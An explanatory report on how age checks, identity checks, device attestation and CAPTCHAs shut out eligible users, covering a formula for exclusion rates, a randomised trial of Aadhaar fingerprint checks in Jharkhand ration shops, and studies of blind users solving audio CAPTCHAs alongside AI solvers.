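# Who Is Locked Out by Online Safety Checks: Age Checks, Identity Checks, CAPTCHAs and Device Attestation

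## How verification checks shut people out, and how to count them

Many online services admit people only after a verification check, in which they must prove who they are, that they are adults, that they are human, or that their phone runs unaltered software. Companies and governments use these checks to keep children away from pornography, thieves away from other people's pensions and automated programs away from ticket sales. The law now requires some of them. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's Online Safety Act obliges pornography sites to confirm that visitors are adults, that Germany has had a comparable rule since 2002, and that Australia's age limit of 16 for social media took effect in December 2025.

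A check makes a false acceptance when it lets through someone the rules mean to stop, and a false rejection when it turns away an eligible user, meaning someone the rules intend to let through. Eligible users can also fail to get access because they lack the right document, give up halfway, or close the page when they see the request. The exclusion rate is the share of eligible users who end up without access for any reason.

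In an invented but ordinary case, a 70-year-old widow who has moved abroad to live with her son fails four checks in one day, although the rules entitle her to pass them all. In the morning her new bank's app will not start on the old phone he gave her. The app depends on device attestation, a signed statement from the phone's hardware or its vendor about which software the phone runs, and this phone stopped receiving updates years ago. At noon she applies for a travel pass on a site that uses a document-and-selfie check, which compares a photographed identity document with a live image of the user's face. Her country is missing from the site's list of accepted documents. In the afternoon a library website shows her a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell humans from automated programs, and she cannot make out the pictures because of her cataracts. In the evening a video service asks for a credit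 card as evidence that she is over 18, but she has never owned one.

### What a check may demand

Each of her four failures has a different cause. A check may require a document, a device, a physical or mental ability, or a tie to a country or institution that the vendor recognises.

Missing documents are the best-counted reason people are shut out. According to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, more than 800 million people, one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. Women's World Banking's policy brief *Why women lack ID* still used the 800 million figure in April 2026. Over half of these people are children whose births nobody registered, so the number of adults without ID is about 400 million or fewer. Many of them live in Sub-Saharan Africa, where about 80% of adults hold an ID and nine countries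 report rates below 70%. In Niger, men are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one.

Those figures cover people with no official ID. Many more lack the document that a given website accepts. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a technical assessment by Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, notes that a significant share of adults have no government ID in places where the law does not require one. Homeless people lose their papers and often lack the address they need to replace them. Poor people may have no passport because they never travel, and no driving licence because they have never owned a car.

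Fewer people have the devices these checks need than have identity documents. In 2024, 86% of the world's adults owned a mobile phone, but only 68% owned a smartphone, which a camera check or an app normally needs, according to the World Bank's *Mobile-Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025). The World Bank's *Mobile phone ownership is widespread. Why is digital inclusion still lagging?* puts smartphone ownership at 33% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa and 40% in South Asia, against around 80% in East Asia and the Pacific and in Europe and Central Asia. Newer figures from ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, cover phones of any kind and show that, among people aged 10 and over, more than 95% own one in high-income countries and 57% in low-income countries.

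Smartphone ownership also varies by age and sex. Pew Research Center surveys, cited in Expanded Ramblings' *Mobile statistics report 2026* (2026), found that 78% of Americans aged 65 and over had a smartphone, compared with 91% of all American adults. In low- and middle-income countries, 73% of men and 64% of women own one, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, a trade-press summary of an industry study. Even people who own a smartphone may have one that a check rejects. The Knight-Georgetown Institute rates the availability of checks that run on a company's server as high if the company accepts any device, and much lower if it accepts only trusted ones. Companies have a serious reason to require trusted devices, because on an untrusted one an attacker can replace the camera's picture with a false one.

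There is no comparable world count for the third demand, ability. CAPTCHAs require sight or hearing. Selfie checks require a person to hold a phone steady and follow instructions. Fingerprint readers require ridges that age and manual work wear down. Blind people, people with tremors or dementia, and people who read poorly all face checks they cannot complete alone. People in the World Bank's surveys cite difficulty reading and typing among their reasons for not owning a phone.

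Recognition is the least visible demand, because a user may hold a valid document or account that the vendor does not process. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's assessment describes many such limits. A mobile operator can confirm a customer's age only where operators restrict minors' phones by default, as in Britain. A credit card is evidence of adulthood only where minors cannot have one. A bank can confirm a customer's age only if it has built the connection, and in most jurisdictions people cannot yet load a government ID onto a phone and use it for age checks. These limits most often affect migrants, refugees and people living in countries the vendor does not support.

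One check often has several requirements. The widow's travel pass required an identity document, a phone with a working camera, the skill to photograph both the document and her own face, and a country on the list. People who lack one of these things tend to lack others too. According to the World Bank, about 41% of adults without an ID in developing countries say they cannot buy a SIM card, so lacking a document can also mean lacking a phone number.

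### From holding the document to getting in

A user can drop out at each step on the way in. She has to hold what the check requires, and the share of eligible users who do is its coverage. She has to attempt the check. Then she has to pass it, at the first try or a later one, or else through a fallback, which is another way to prove the same thing when the first one fails or is unavailable. For any group of eligible users the exclusion rate follows from three shares:

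E = 1 − (c × a × p)

Here c is coverage, a is the share of those covered who attempt the check, and p is the share of those attempting who eventually pass. Each share is calculated only among people who got through the step before, so the product is exact even if the steps are not independent.

World Bank data provide partial evidence on the first two steps for one kind of credential. In the surveyed countries that have a digital ID for online transactions, around 32% of adults reported owning one and 23% reported having used it. More than a quarter of the holders had never used theirs. Some of them surely had no need to, so a has to be a share of the people who want the service.

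Suppose, for illustration, that c = 0.90, a = 0.85 and p = 0.95. Of 1,000 eligible users, 900 hold an accepted document, 765 of those try the check, and about 727 get in. The exclusion rate is 27.3%. The service's log covers only the 765 who tried, so it shows 38 failures, or 5%. The other 235 of the 273 excluded people don't appear in the log, 100 because they had no accepted document and 135 because they had one but didn't try the check. Flawless software would let in only the 38 who tried and failed.

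Companies often offer a fallback only after a failure, such as a human reviewer for rejected selfies, and this can help only people who have already tried. A fallback that doesn't need the missing document or device, and that users learn about before they start, raises c and perhaps a. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives an example in its *Digital Identity Guidelines*. If an organisation finds that part of its public has no affordable fast internet for remote identity checks, it could send staff to check people in person at a community centre, at the nearest post office or at home. The table applies several changes to the same illustrative case.

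| Change | c | a | p | Exclusion rate | Failures in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 27.3% | 5% |
| Flawless software | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 23.5% | 0% |
| Human review rescues half of those who fail | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.975 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| In-person route for half of those without the document | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 23.3% | 5% |
| The same route, and more people try | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 14.3% | 5% |
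| The same again, but the newcomers fail more often | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 18.8% | 10% |

In the last row, the log looks twice as bad as it did at the start, even though the exclusion rate has fallen by almost a third. A manager who looked only at the log would cancel the in-person route.

Adding verification methods helps less when the same people lack all of them. Two methods that each cover 80% of users together cover 96% if lacking one is unrelated to lacking the other, but only 80% if the same people lack both. A bank login and a credit card both depend on having a bank, and the World Bank counts 1.3 billion adults with no financial account of any kind. The figure on SIM cards suggests that gaps in documents and phones also overlap a good deal.

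### Why averages and logs mislead

Vendors usually describe a check by its accuracy. In *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies*, a study for two British regulators, Allen, McColl and colleagues (2023) explored a single headline accuracy figure for age checks, with bands running from "basic" (90% and above) to "strict" (99.99% and above). They sensibly aimed to give newcomers something to compare, and wanted vendors to publish error rates and fairness measures beside the figure. They also warned that accuracy differs from overall effectiveness. A headline figure combines false rejections with false acceptances, and it depends on who took the test. In age estimation, people close to the age limit are the hardest to classify, so testing mostly 50-year-olds makes the software look more accurate than it is near the limit.

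The largest public test of document-and-selfie checks shows that a product's average error rate can hide differences between groups. The US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people between August 2023 and April 2024 and had them try five commercial products on their own phones. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, by Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, reports average false rejection rates of 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1%. The product at 15.8% rejected Black participants, and participants with the darkest skin tones, more often than its margin of error could explain, although its average was close to those of the products at 14.3% and 14.6%. For the product at 10.5%, the results for every group were within the margin of error.

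A product can be rated equitable even if it rejects some groups much more often than others. The researchers called a product equitable when each group's rejection rate fell within a band around the product's average, and the width of that band depends mostly on how many people each group contains. For the product that averaged 14.3%, the band ran from 6.4% to 22.2%, so a group could have had a rejection rate of 22% without being flagged. Groups too small to appear in the sample, such as people living on the street, could not be flagged at all.

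Differences between groups also compound over the three steps. Suppose a tenth of the eligible users in the worked case belong to a group with c = 0.80, a = 0.75 and p = 0.85. Each share is only ten points below the overall one, but the group's exclusion rate is 49%. The overall exclusion rate is still 27.3% if everyone else's is about 25%. The group makes up less than 8% of the people who attempt the check in the log, because so many of its members never start, and this share would shrink further if the check deterred more of them. Its 15% failure rate is therefore hidden in the overall failure rate of 5%.

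NIST's guidelines are more demanding than most about what a service should record, but they also miss people who never start a check. The fail rate is the percentage of unique users who start identity proofing but cannot complete all the steps. The abandonment rate is the percentage who start but do not finish, without having failed any step. Both rates include impostors, whom the check is meant to stop, so NIST recommends an adjusted fail rate that allows for attempts the service suspects of fraud. The guidelines also suggest comparing results by postcode, region, age or sex to find groups that do worse without collecting more personal data. They list help-desk calls and requests for redress as well, though these come from people who knew whom to contact.

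Differences in units can mislead in the same way. NIST counts people, whereas Fatima and colleagues divided rejections by attempts. A user who fails twice and gets in on the third try adds two failures to a count of attempts and none to a count of people. Their rates therefore can't be used directly as 1 − p in the formula. They describe a bad first encounter, which a real user might or might not overcome.

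### Finding the people who never try

Four methods reach beyond the log, and each of them answers a different part of the question.

Household surveys measure coverage. *The Global Findex Database 2025* (World Bank, 2025) is based on interviews with nearly 150,000 adults in more than 140 countries, including people who had never gone online. The figures on IDs and smartphones come from these interviews. Interviewers can also ask why people lack something, and the World Bank found that cost is the main obstacle for adults without a smartphone. But surveys record only what people report, and someone who owns a smartphone may not know that its software is too old for a bank's app. Interviewers are most likely to miss people without a household, including many homeless people and many recent migrants.

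A test with recruited users measures the check itself. Researchers know that every participant is genuine, so every rejection is a false one, which logs cannot show. But coverage and attempts are close to 100% by design. Everyone in the American test had an identity card and a phone, and had agreed to take part. The results leave out participants who abandoned the study midway for technical or personal reasons, although an exclusion rate should include people whose phones cannot finish the process. Leaving them out makes exclusion look lower, but another feature of the test made it look higher. Participants never learned whether a product had accepted them, so a rejected person had no cue to try again in better light.

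Neither method shows what happens when a real service switches a check on. Researchers can study that using a staggered rollout, in which the check reaches some regions or customers earlier than others. Suppose use of a service falls by 20% where the check has arrived and by 4% where it has not. The check then accounts for about 16 percentage points of the fall, assuming use would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. That assumption is the method's main weakness, because officials rarely choose the order at random. They may begin where fraud is worst, or where internet access is best.

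A randomised trial removes the doubt by using a lottery to decide who gets the check first, as economists did for fingerprint checks in Indian ration shops. Like a staggered rollout, it captures everyone the check deters, including people who never appear in a log. With both methods, however, the drop in use combines eligible users who lost access, ineligible users whom the check rightly stopped, and users of either kind who moved to a service without the check (displacement). Separating these groups requires finding the missing users and establishing what each was entitled to.

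Counting the people a check shuts out is much easier for a pension than for a website. A pension office has a register of the people it owes money to, and can compare it with the list of people who passed the check. A video site has no list of the adults who would have visited without the check, so researchers have to estimate the exclusion rate by comparison with a place or period that didn't have one.

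### Unable or unwilling

In the worked case, 135 people had a document but stayed away. Some of them could not manage the check, or wrongly believed that it would reject them. Others could have passed in a minute but did not want to. Specialists disagree about whether this second group counts as excluded, and statistics cannot settle the question.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's criterion of availability concerns how far the eligible population can use a system, so it does not cover people who refuse a system they could use. Lueks and colleagues list exclusion among the side effects of age checks. They treat acceptance separately and consider it important because people who dislike a method may not use it or may look for ways round it. NIST, by contrast, tells organisations to weigh the impact on legitimate users who cannot get in together with the impact on those who give up because of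 friction or frustration.

There is a good case for leaving people who refuse a check out of the exclusion rate. A man who won't show his passport to a pornography site has chosen his privacy over the site, as has a customer who leaves a shop when the cashier asks for ID. If every refusal counts, a boycott can raise the exclusion rate of a check that everyone is able to pass, and the check's designer could do little about it. Money for fallback methods is also limited, and people who have no way to pass have a stronger claim on it.

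Whether people refuse a check depends on what it asks for. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a user who shows a physical ID reveals her identity and other details such as her address, and the company may misuse the picture of her face. With some digital IDs, she could reveal only that she is old enough. A woman hiding from a violent former partner, or a migrant who fears that the data will reach the immigration authorities, risks far more by showing a physical ID than most people do. Lueks and colleagues point to a provision of German law that requires providers to let people use digital services anonymously or under a pseudonym where this is technically feasible and reasonable. They think that compulsory accounts for age checks may conflict with it.

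The two kinds of people are also hard to tell apart, because ability often depends on price. GSMA (2026), the mobile industry's trade body, reports that at the end of 2025 an entry-level handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of their average monthly income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. It expects those costs to rise steeply. A person on that income could, in some sense, buy the phone by going without other things. People also don't always control the devices they have. The World Bank cites research in Tanzania and Malawi in which women who received free phones often sold them or lost control of them to a relative.

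It is probably most useful to count everyone who turned back as excluded, and to publish how many refused the check and how many could not manage it. If 90 of the 135 had refused and 45 could not manage, the worked case would have a full exclusion rate of 27.3% and a rate for inability alone of 18.3%. Interviews can separate the two groups, though imperfectly, since a man who cannot read the instructions may prefer to say that he was not interested. An experiment is more reliable. The service offers a less revealing check to a random half of the people who turned back and counts how many return. Those who return objected to the method but still wanted the service.

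## Aadhaar fingerprint checks in Indian ration shops

Indian ration shops scan recipients' fingerprints to prevent fraud, not online harm. This report includes them alongside age checks and CAPTCHAs because economists measured in a randomised trial how many rightful recipients the scans shut out. People who leave without food were probably unable to pass the check rather than unwilling to take it, since hardly anyone refuses food over privacy.

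### What had to work before a household got its grain

India's Public Distribution System supplies cheap or free grain to about 800 million people through licensed local shops. The standard entitlement is 5 kg per person per month. The government hands out 56 to 58 million tonnes a year and has budgeted 2.03 trillion rupees (about $24 billion) for food subsidies in the 2026 financial year, according to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication of 800M ration beneficiaries underway*.

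Shop dealers have long diverted some of this grain. Leakage is the gap between what the state sends to the shops and what households receive. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by the economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi, reports household survey estimates that put leakage in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, at 80 to 85% between 2001 and 2008. By early 2017 it had fallen to about 20%. Some of the remaining leakage came from dealers giving short measure, such as handing over 20 kg and recording 25. The rest came from dealers recording sales to families who had received nothing.

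Aadhaar, which was meant to stop ration fraud, is a 12-digit number that the Unique Identification Authority of India ties to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. About 1.38 billion people held one by October 2024. Before the fingerprint checks, a family in Jharkhand showed a paper ration card and the dealer wrote the sale in a ledger. Afterwards, someone in the family needed an Aadhaar number linked to the card and had to put a finger on a reader in the shop at every visit. Unless the shop was allowed to work offline, the machine then sent the number and the print over a network to be matched against a central database.

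The check therefore worked only when several unreliable technologies worked at once, as the research group r.i.c.e. noted in *Aadhaar, biometrics, and the PDS in Jharkhand*. If the fingerprint reader, the connection and the fingerprint each work on 95% of visits, and their failures are unrelated, all three work on only about 86%. A household with no linked Aadhaar number fails every time.

### The trial

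Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) worked with Jharkhand's government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts adopted fingerprint checks, and analysed the results in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. Shops in 87 sub-districts started in about August 2016 and shops in the other 45 in May 2017, which left several months to compare the two groups.

In early 2017 the researchers surveyed households in both groups. They drew their sample from the state's ration cardholders, so it included families who had stopped collecting grain, and it represented 15.1 million people. They then compared what families had received with official records of what the state had sent to the shops. The survey alone would have missed any money the state saved, and spending records alone could not show whether the savings came from less theft or from families receiving less.

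The check alone did not reduce leakage. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a 2020 reply by Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar to Drèze and his co-authors, estimates that exclusion rose by 2.4%, concentrated among households that had not linked an Aadhaar number when the check began. The working paper of the same year estimates that these households lost an average of 10% of the value of their rations. Collecting rations also cost the average household slightly more, because people made more wasted trips, presumably after failed scans.

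Dealers lost nothing because the state still sent every shop enough grain for every registered household, whatever the machines recorded, and because a fingerprint is evidence that someone came to the shop but not of how much grain they took home. The check was also aimed at a small problem, since at most 3% of ration cards were fake.

Drèze and colleagues had reached the same verdict from a smaller survey in June 2017 of 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages, though the two teams disagree about much else. They called the reform "pain without gain" and found that it hurt widows, old people and manual workers most.

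### When the state cut the shops' supplies

In July 2017 Jharkhand began using the machines' records to decide how much grain each shop got, a policy known as reconciliation. If a shop was due 100 sacks a month and had recorded sales of only 80, the state assumed 20 were still in the storeroom and sent 80 the next time. Dealers now needed a fingerprint to record a false sale, and any grain they sold on the side was deducted from their next delivery.

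The state also applied the rule retroactively, holding dealers in the areas that had adopted the check early responsible for up to 11 months of unrecorded sales. According to the records, the average dealer there had more than 7.7 tonnes in stock, about a month's supply for his customers. Many dealers had long since disposed of some or all of it, and some told their customers that no grain had come that month.

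In the first month of the policy, an additional 1.6 million people received no rations. Of every 100 kg the state withheld that month, 66 kg would otherwise have been lost to leakage and 34 kg would have reached families. Over the policy's four months, the split was 51 to 49. Dealers and recipients complained, and the state suspended reconciliation. It resumed the policy in August 2018, after the study had ended. The published paper estimates that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

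The two teams disagree about whether leakage fell. Muralidharan and colleagues have good evidence that reconciliation caused the drop in supplies. Supplies of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no such drop. The cuts were larger in the areas randomly chosen to go first, where dealers had built up bigger stocks on paper. Before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas also expected the future bribe for a shop licence to be 72% lower than other dealers did, which suggests that they expected to steal less.

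Drèze and colleagues reply that the state was recovering grain stolen in earlier months, and that a reform that collapsed so quickly had achieved little. In their closing comment of November 2020, they say they have seen no convincing evidence of a sustained reduction. They are right about duration, since the trial can't show what a lasting policy would do, but the drop is hard to explain in any other way.

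The researchers who ran the trial also estimated what would have happened if every dealer had started with no stock on paper. Using the fact that some areas had, by chance, much larger paper stocks than others, they concluded that leakage would still have fallen, though by less, with no significant harm to recipients on average. Drèze and colleagues consider this very speculative. The random assignment makes the estimate more credible than they allow, but nobody had tried the policy it describes, and a small group could be consistently harmed even if recipients on average were not.

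The paper's example of a widow with rough fingerprints suggests who would be in that group. Before reconciliation, the dealer gave her rice even though the scan failed, because it cost him nothing. Afterwards, every kilo he gave her without a successful scan came off his next delivery, so a false rejection, which had been a nuisance, gave him a reason to send her away.

### Savings and denied rations

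The government has a serious case for the checks. Each percentage point of grain lost to leakage amounts to more than half a million tonnes a year. Digital records let officials see which shops sell less than they receive. They also help migrant workers, who can collect rations away from home only if the system shows at once whether somebody has already collected them elsewhere. In July 2026 the central government reported that 99.7% of ration cards had a linked Aadhaar number and that 99.8% of shops had the machines, according to Kashmir Life's *Centre Says 99.7 Per Cent PDS Ration Cards Aadhaar-Linked*.

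The best-known savings figure comes from the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, who claimed nearly $40 billion over eight years, according to Biometric Update's *India transforming public finance with digital identity and biometrics*. The figure covers direct benefit transfers in general, not just grain. The trial supports the claim that the state can use fingerprint records to cut fraud, but between a third and a half of the grain the state saved in Jharkhand came from rightful recipients. This is a reason to distrust any total that counts all unspent money as fraud prevented.

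In March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary declared nearly 300,000 ration cards without a linked Aadhaar number invalid, and in September the government listed the cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements. The trial's data showed that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households. Cards without a link tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families, and nobody had told them about the cancellation. Drèze and colleagues write that Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl from one such family, died that September after prolonged hunger. Cancelling unlinked cards also raises the percentage of remaining cards that are linked, even if no more families link theirs.

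Reports of denied benefits have continued. The Wire's *Digital Exclusion* describes Sukra Oram, 82, who was enrolled in Aadhaar but could no longer pass a fingerprint scan after her hands changed with age. She died without recovering her benefits. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* counts about 20.3 million failures among 312 million biometric attempts a month, or 6.5%. That figure covers banking and other services as well as welfare, and it counts attempts rather than people. Some failures may not be real, since Drèze and colleagues report that dealers sometimes tell a customer her scan has failed when it has not.

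A trial can show how much exclusion came with a given cut in fraud, but not that cutting fraud requires exclusion. Leakage in Jharkhand fell from over 80% to about 20% before the fingerprint check was introduced. Drèze and colleagues credit reforms such as computerised records, public audits and telling people what they were owed, several of which also reduced exclusion. They would prefer smartcards to fingerprint checks, since smartcards can produce the same sales records.

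An earlier trial by Muralidharan and colleagues in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, supports the same conclusion. The state introduced offline biometric smartcards for paying pensions and public-works wages. Leakage fell and recipients had a better experience, but the government saved no money because the recovered funds went to the intended recipients.

### Exemptions and overrides

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two states mainly to political priorities. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service and gave officials generous powers to pay people whose scans failed, while Jharkhand wanted to save money and its equivalent provisions were "de facto not available". The comparison suggests that manual overrides help, but it can't isolate their effect, because Andhra Pradesh also brought payment agents into the villages and used different technology. Connectivity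 probably wasn't decisive, since the researchers found no sign that the check did more harm in parts of Jharkhand with worse data connections.

An override that lets dealers record sales without a fingerprint also lets them invent sales. But once the state ties deliveries to recorded sales, an override that leaves no record is almost useless, because the dealer bears the loss of any grain he gives out under it. A workable override has to record the sale and mark it as an exception, so that auditors can question shops with unusually many exceptions.

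Written rules have not been enough to protect people without an Aadhaar number. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) reports that the Aadhaar authority has repeatedly had to remind other agencies that they may not refuse genuine beneficiaries for lacking a number, and has threatened legal action. In October 2026 the social justice ministry announced that people could get benefits without Aadhaar, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026), but the ministry's notice covers its own schemes and not rations.

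Local officials have added their own fallbacks. In June 2026 one district put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration shops for old people and labourers whose fingerprints fail. People who have had a lens fitted in an eye since they enrolled must update their record before they can use the scanner, according to the Punjabi-language newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). Many of them will be old people who have had cataract surgery.

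The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reports that elderly cardholders in Kushinagar, Uttar Pradesh, who fail both scans can now use a code sent to a mobile phone. This helps only those who have a phone. Nobody appears to have measured how many people these newer fallbacks reach.

The central government planned to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October 2026 and give their holders three months to reactivate them by proving their identity again, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). Officials are looking for fake and ineligible cards among those unused for six months, the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports. Some of these cards surely belong to people who have died or no longer need the grain. But the records don't distinguish these people from families who gave up after repeated failed scans and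 would have to pass another identity check to reactivate their cards.

Tamil Nadu told its officials not to stop supplies to any cardholder, including those who had not registered fingerprints, according to the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026). Kerala asked for more time to complete e-KYC, according to Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026).

### What made the exclusion countable

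The fingerprint readers were rolled out in random order, which gave the researchers the comparison group they needed to separate the readers' effect from the effects of a bad harvest, a late delivery or the general improvement in Jharkhand's shops.

They also needed a list of households compiled independently of the fingerprint check. Because they started from ration cards rather than successful scans, they could visit families that had stopped collecting rations and ask why, and they found that most cancelled cards belonged to real people. Such a list is easily lost if officials delete every card that goes unused for six months. The register would then gradually fill with people who can pass the scan, and a survey based on it would find very little exclusion.

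## CAPTCHAs and blind users

Websites have no list of the people entitled to use them, so researchers have instead measured how often blind volunteers solve CAPTCHAs. They have also tested software, which now solves some CAPTCHAs more often than the volunteers do.

### The premise and the main kinds

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the CAPTCHA to keep out automated programs, or bots, which sign up for accounts in bulk, post spam and buy up tickets. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". It depends on a task that people can do easily and programs can hardly do at all.

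The oldest CAPTCHAs show distorted letters for the user to type. In image puzzles, she picks out the squares that contain a car, or turns an animal until it faces the right way. Audio puzzles, which sites added for people who cannot see, play letters, digits or words over background noise. The listener types what she hears or, in some puzzles, follows a rule, such as counting how often the digit 6 occurs.

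Background scoring may involve no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA is by far the most common product, according to *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from W3C, the consortium that writes the web's standards. It uses data such as mouse clicks, cookies and browser plugins to estimate whether a visitor is human. Its third version gives the site a score, and the site's owner decides what to do with visitors whose score is ambiguous.

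Blind people mostly use the web through a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. It needs a written description to convey a picture, but describing a CAPTCHA's distorted letters would give bots the answer. A blind user therefore needs either a good background score or an audio puzzle she can solve.

### Why an audio puzzle clashes with a screen reader

A sighted user sees the picture and the answer box together, and can look at the picture for as long as she likes. A blind user solving an audio CAPTCHA has to hear everything one thing at a time. She moves through the page by keyboard until her screen reader announces the play button, then presses it. The recording starts at once, while she is still on the button. As she moves to the answer box, the screen reader announces what she passes and talks over the first characters.

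Once there, she types the first character she heard. The screen reader speaks it over the next character in the recording. She can avoid the overlap by typing only after the recording ends, but then she has to remember six or more random characters. If she misses one, she must go back to the play button. Many sites then play a new puzzle, so she has to start over.

Audio CAPTCHAs are hard to follow even in a quiet room. Sites distort the recordings to defeat speech recognition, and W3C notes that listeners can mistake background noise for words or be unsure whether to type "7" or "seven". Thatcher (2009), in *CAPTCHAs, CAPTCHAs everywhere*, praised AOL's efforts to make its controls accessible, but thought the recordings were so garbled that the interface had to be nearly perfect.

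### How blind people have fared since 2009

In *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, Bigham and Cavender (2009) tested ten types of audio puzzle from sites such as Google, Facebook and PayPal on 162 people, 89 of them blind. Blind participants solved 43% of the audio puzzles on the first try and took 51 seconds on average. Sighted participants solved 39% of the audio puzzles and nearly 80% of the visual ones, which took them about 10 seconds each. Blind participants were therefore no worse than sighted ones at audio puzzles, but the audio puzzles that sites gave blind users were harder than the visual ones.

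Trying again rarely helped. If each try had an independent 43% chance of success, about 81% of puzzles would have been solved within three tries (1 − 0.57³), but many were still unsolved after the third. Bigham and Cavender also describe an introductory programming course that required students to pass an audio CAPTCHA, which none of the fifteen blind high-school students in the class could do.

The two researchers then changed the controls but not the recordings. Users could play, pause and rewind with single keys from inside the answer box, so they no longer had to move between it and the playback buttons. First-try success among blind participants rose from 42.9% to 68.5%. The new controls did not make the CAPTCHAs easier for bots, so the old ones had been shutting people out without improving security.

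Eleven years later the standard design was no easier. Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Blind and Human*, tested 67 visually impaired people, most of them in the United States and India, on an imitation of the standard puzzle and on four new designs. Participants solved 42.9% of the imitation puzzles. They did much better on the new designs, in which they kept a running total of spoken sums (89.2%), counted how often one character occurred (86.9%), transcribed characters separated by two-second pauses (76.2%) or counted sounds of a given type, such as birdsong (70.3%). All four were also faster to solve.

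The 42.9% comes from only three puzzles, one per weekly session, and participants solved one of them 17% of the time. The direction of the result is still convincing, because every new design beat the old one even though users already knew the old one from daily browsing. The volunteers were better placed than most blind people, since they spoke good English, were 33 years old on average and could manage a video call while using a screen reader.

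WebAIM, an organisation that works on web accessibility, asks screen reader users to rank the worst obstacles they meet online. CAPTCHAs came first in October 2017 (*Screen Reader User Survey #7 Results*) and again in the winter of 2023–24, "by a notable margin" among 1,539 respondents (*Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*). The order of the list had hardly changed in 14 years. WebAIM did not control who answered. Its question also describes CAPTCHAs as images of text, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the image and how much from the audio fallback. About two thirds of respondents rarely or never contact a website's owner about a barrier, so complaints understate the problem.

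Audio CAPTCHAs are no alternative for people who can neither see nor hear well. In the summer of 2026, 6.5% of the 1,780 people in WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing.

### Easier for people, easier for programs

Site owners use noisy audio CAPTCHAs to make them harder for programs to solve. In Marketplace's *Why blind internet users are angry with Google, CAPTCHA* (2013), a user describes listening to one puzzle about 30 times and still failing. Bigham, by then a professor at Carnegie Mellon, said the audio systems people found easier were probably also the easiest for programs. "I think if there were an obvious better model, we'd be using it," he said.

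Fanelle and colleagues found the trade-off in one of their own designs, where the two-second pauses that kept the screen reader from talking over the puzzle also helped Google's speech recogniser. It transcribed six of the nine recordings with pauses and none of the three standard ones. It did worse on their other designs, transcribing two of nine recordings for the sums and one of nine for character counting, and fully recognising none for the sound types. But puzzles with small numbers as answers are open to guessing, and a random guess would be right about 9% of the time in a counting task. Davidson et al. (2014), in *jCaptcha Accessible human validation*, cite a suggested target of about 90% success for people and 0.01% for programs.

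The noise in audio puzzles had not kept programs out. Fanelle and colleagues list attacks that broke 45% of Yahoo's audio puzzles and 83% of eBay's in 2011, and 98% of Google's in 2017. W3C cites researchers at the University of Maryland who solved 90% of Google's audio puzzles with Google's own speech recognition service. Blind people solved well under half of the standard puzzles, so the distortion probably blocked them more often than it blocked the better-equipped attackers.

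### The 2026 test

In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested people and newer software on the same audio puzzles. They took 30 puzzles from each of seven schemes that they call widely deployed, although two, Math and Character, are prototypes by Fanelle and colleagues. Of the 63 people tested, 36 had visual impairments.

Three AI models that process audio directly (Qwen-Audio-Chat, SeaLLMs-Audio-7B and Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct) solved 41.7% of the puzzles on average. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o transcription model, with GPT-4o working out the answers from their transcripts, solved 50.0%. People solved 61.9% on the first try.

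That human figure counts a puzzle as solved on the first try only if all three testers managed it, because Ding and colleagues recorded the largest number of tries that any of the three needed. The average tester's first-try success rate was therefore between 62%, if all three testers failed each of the remaining puzzles on the first try, and 87%, if only one did. The table gives this range for each scheme, along with the score of the most successful solver.

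| Scheme | Puzzles all three testers solved first time | Possible rate for the average tester | Best AI solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geetest (digits, no noise) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Google (distorted speech) | 23% | 23–74% | 97% |
| MTCaptcha (digits over music) | 80% | 80–93% | 47% |
| Telephone (phone-quality sound) | 23% | 23–74% | 30% |
| Math (spoken sums) | 80% | 80–93% | 63% |
| Character (counting a digit) | 50% | 50–83% | 97% |
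| Arkose Labs (classifying sounds) | 77% | 77–92% | 47% |

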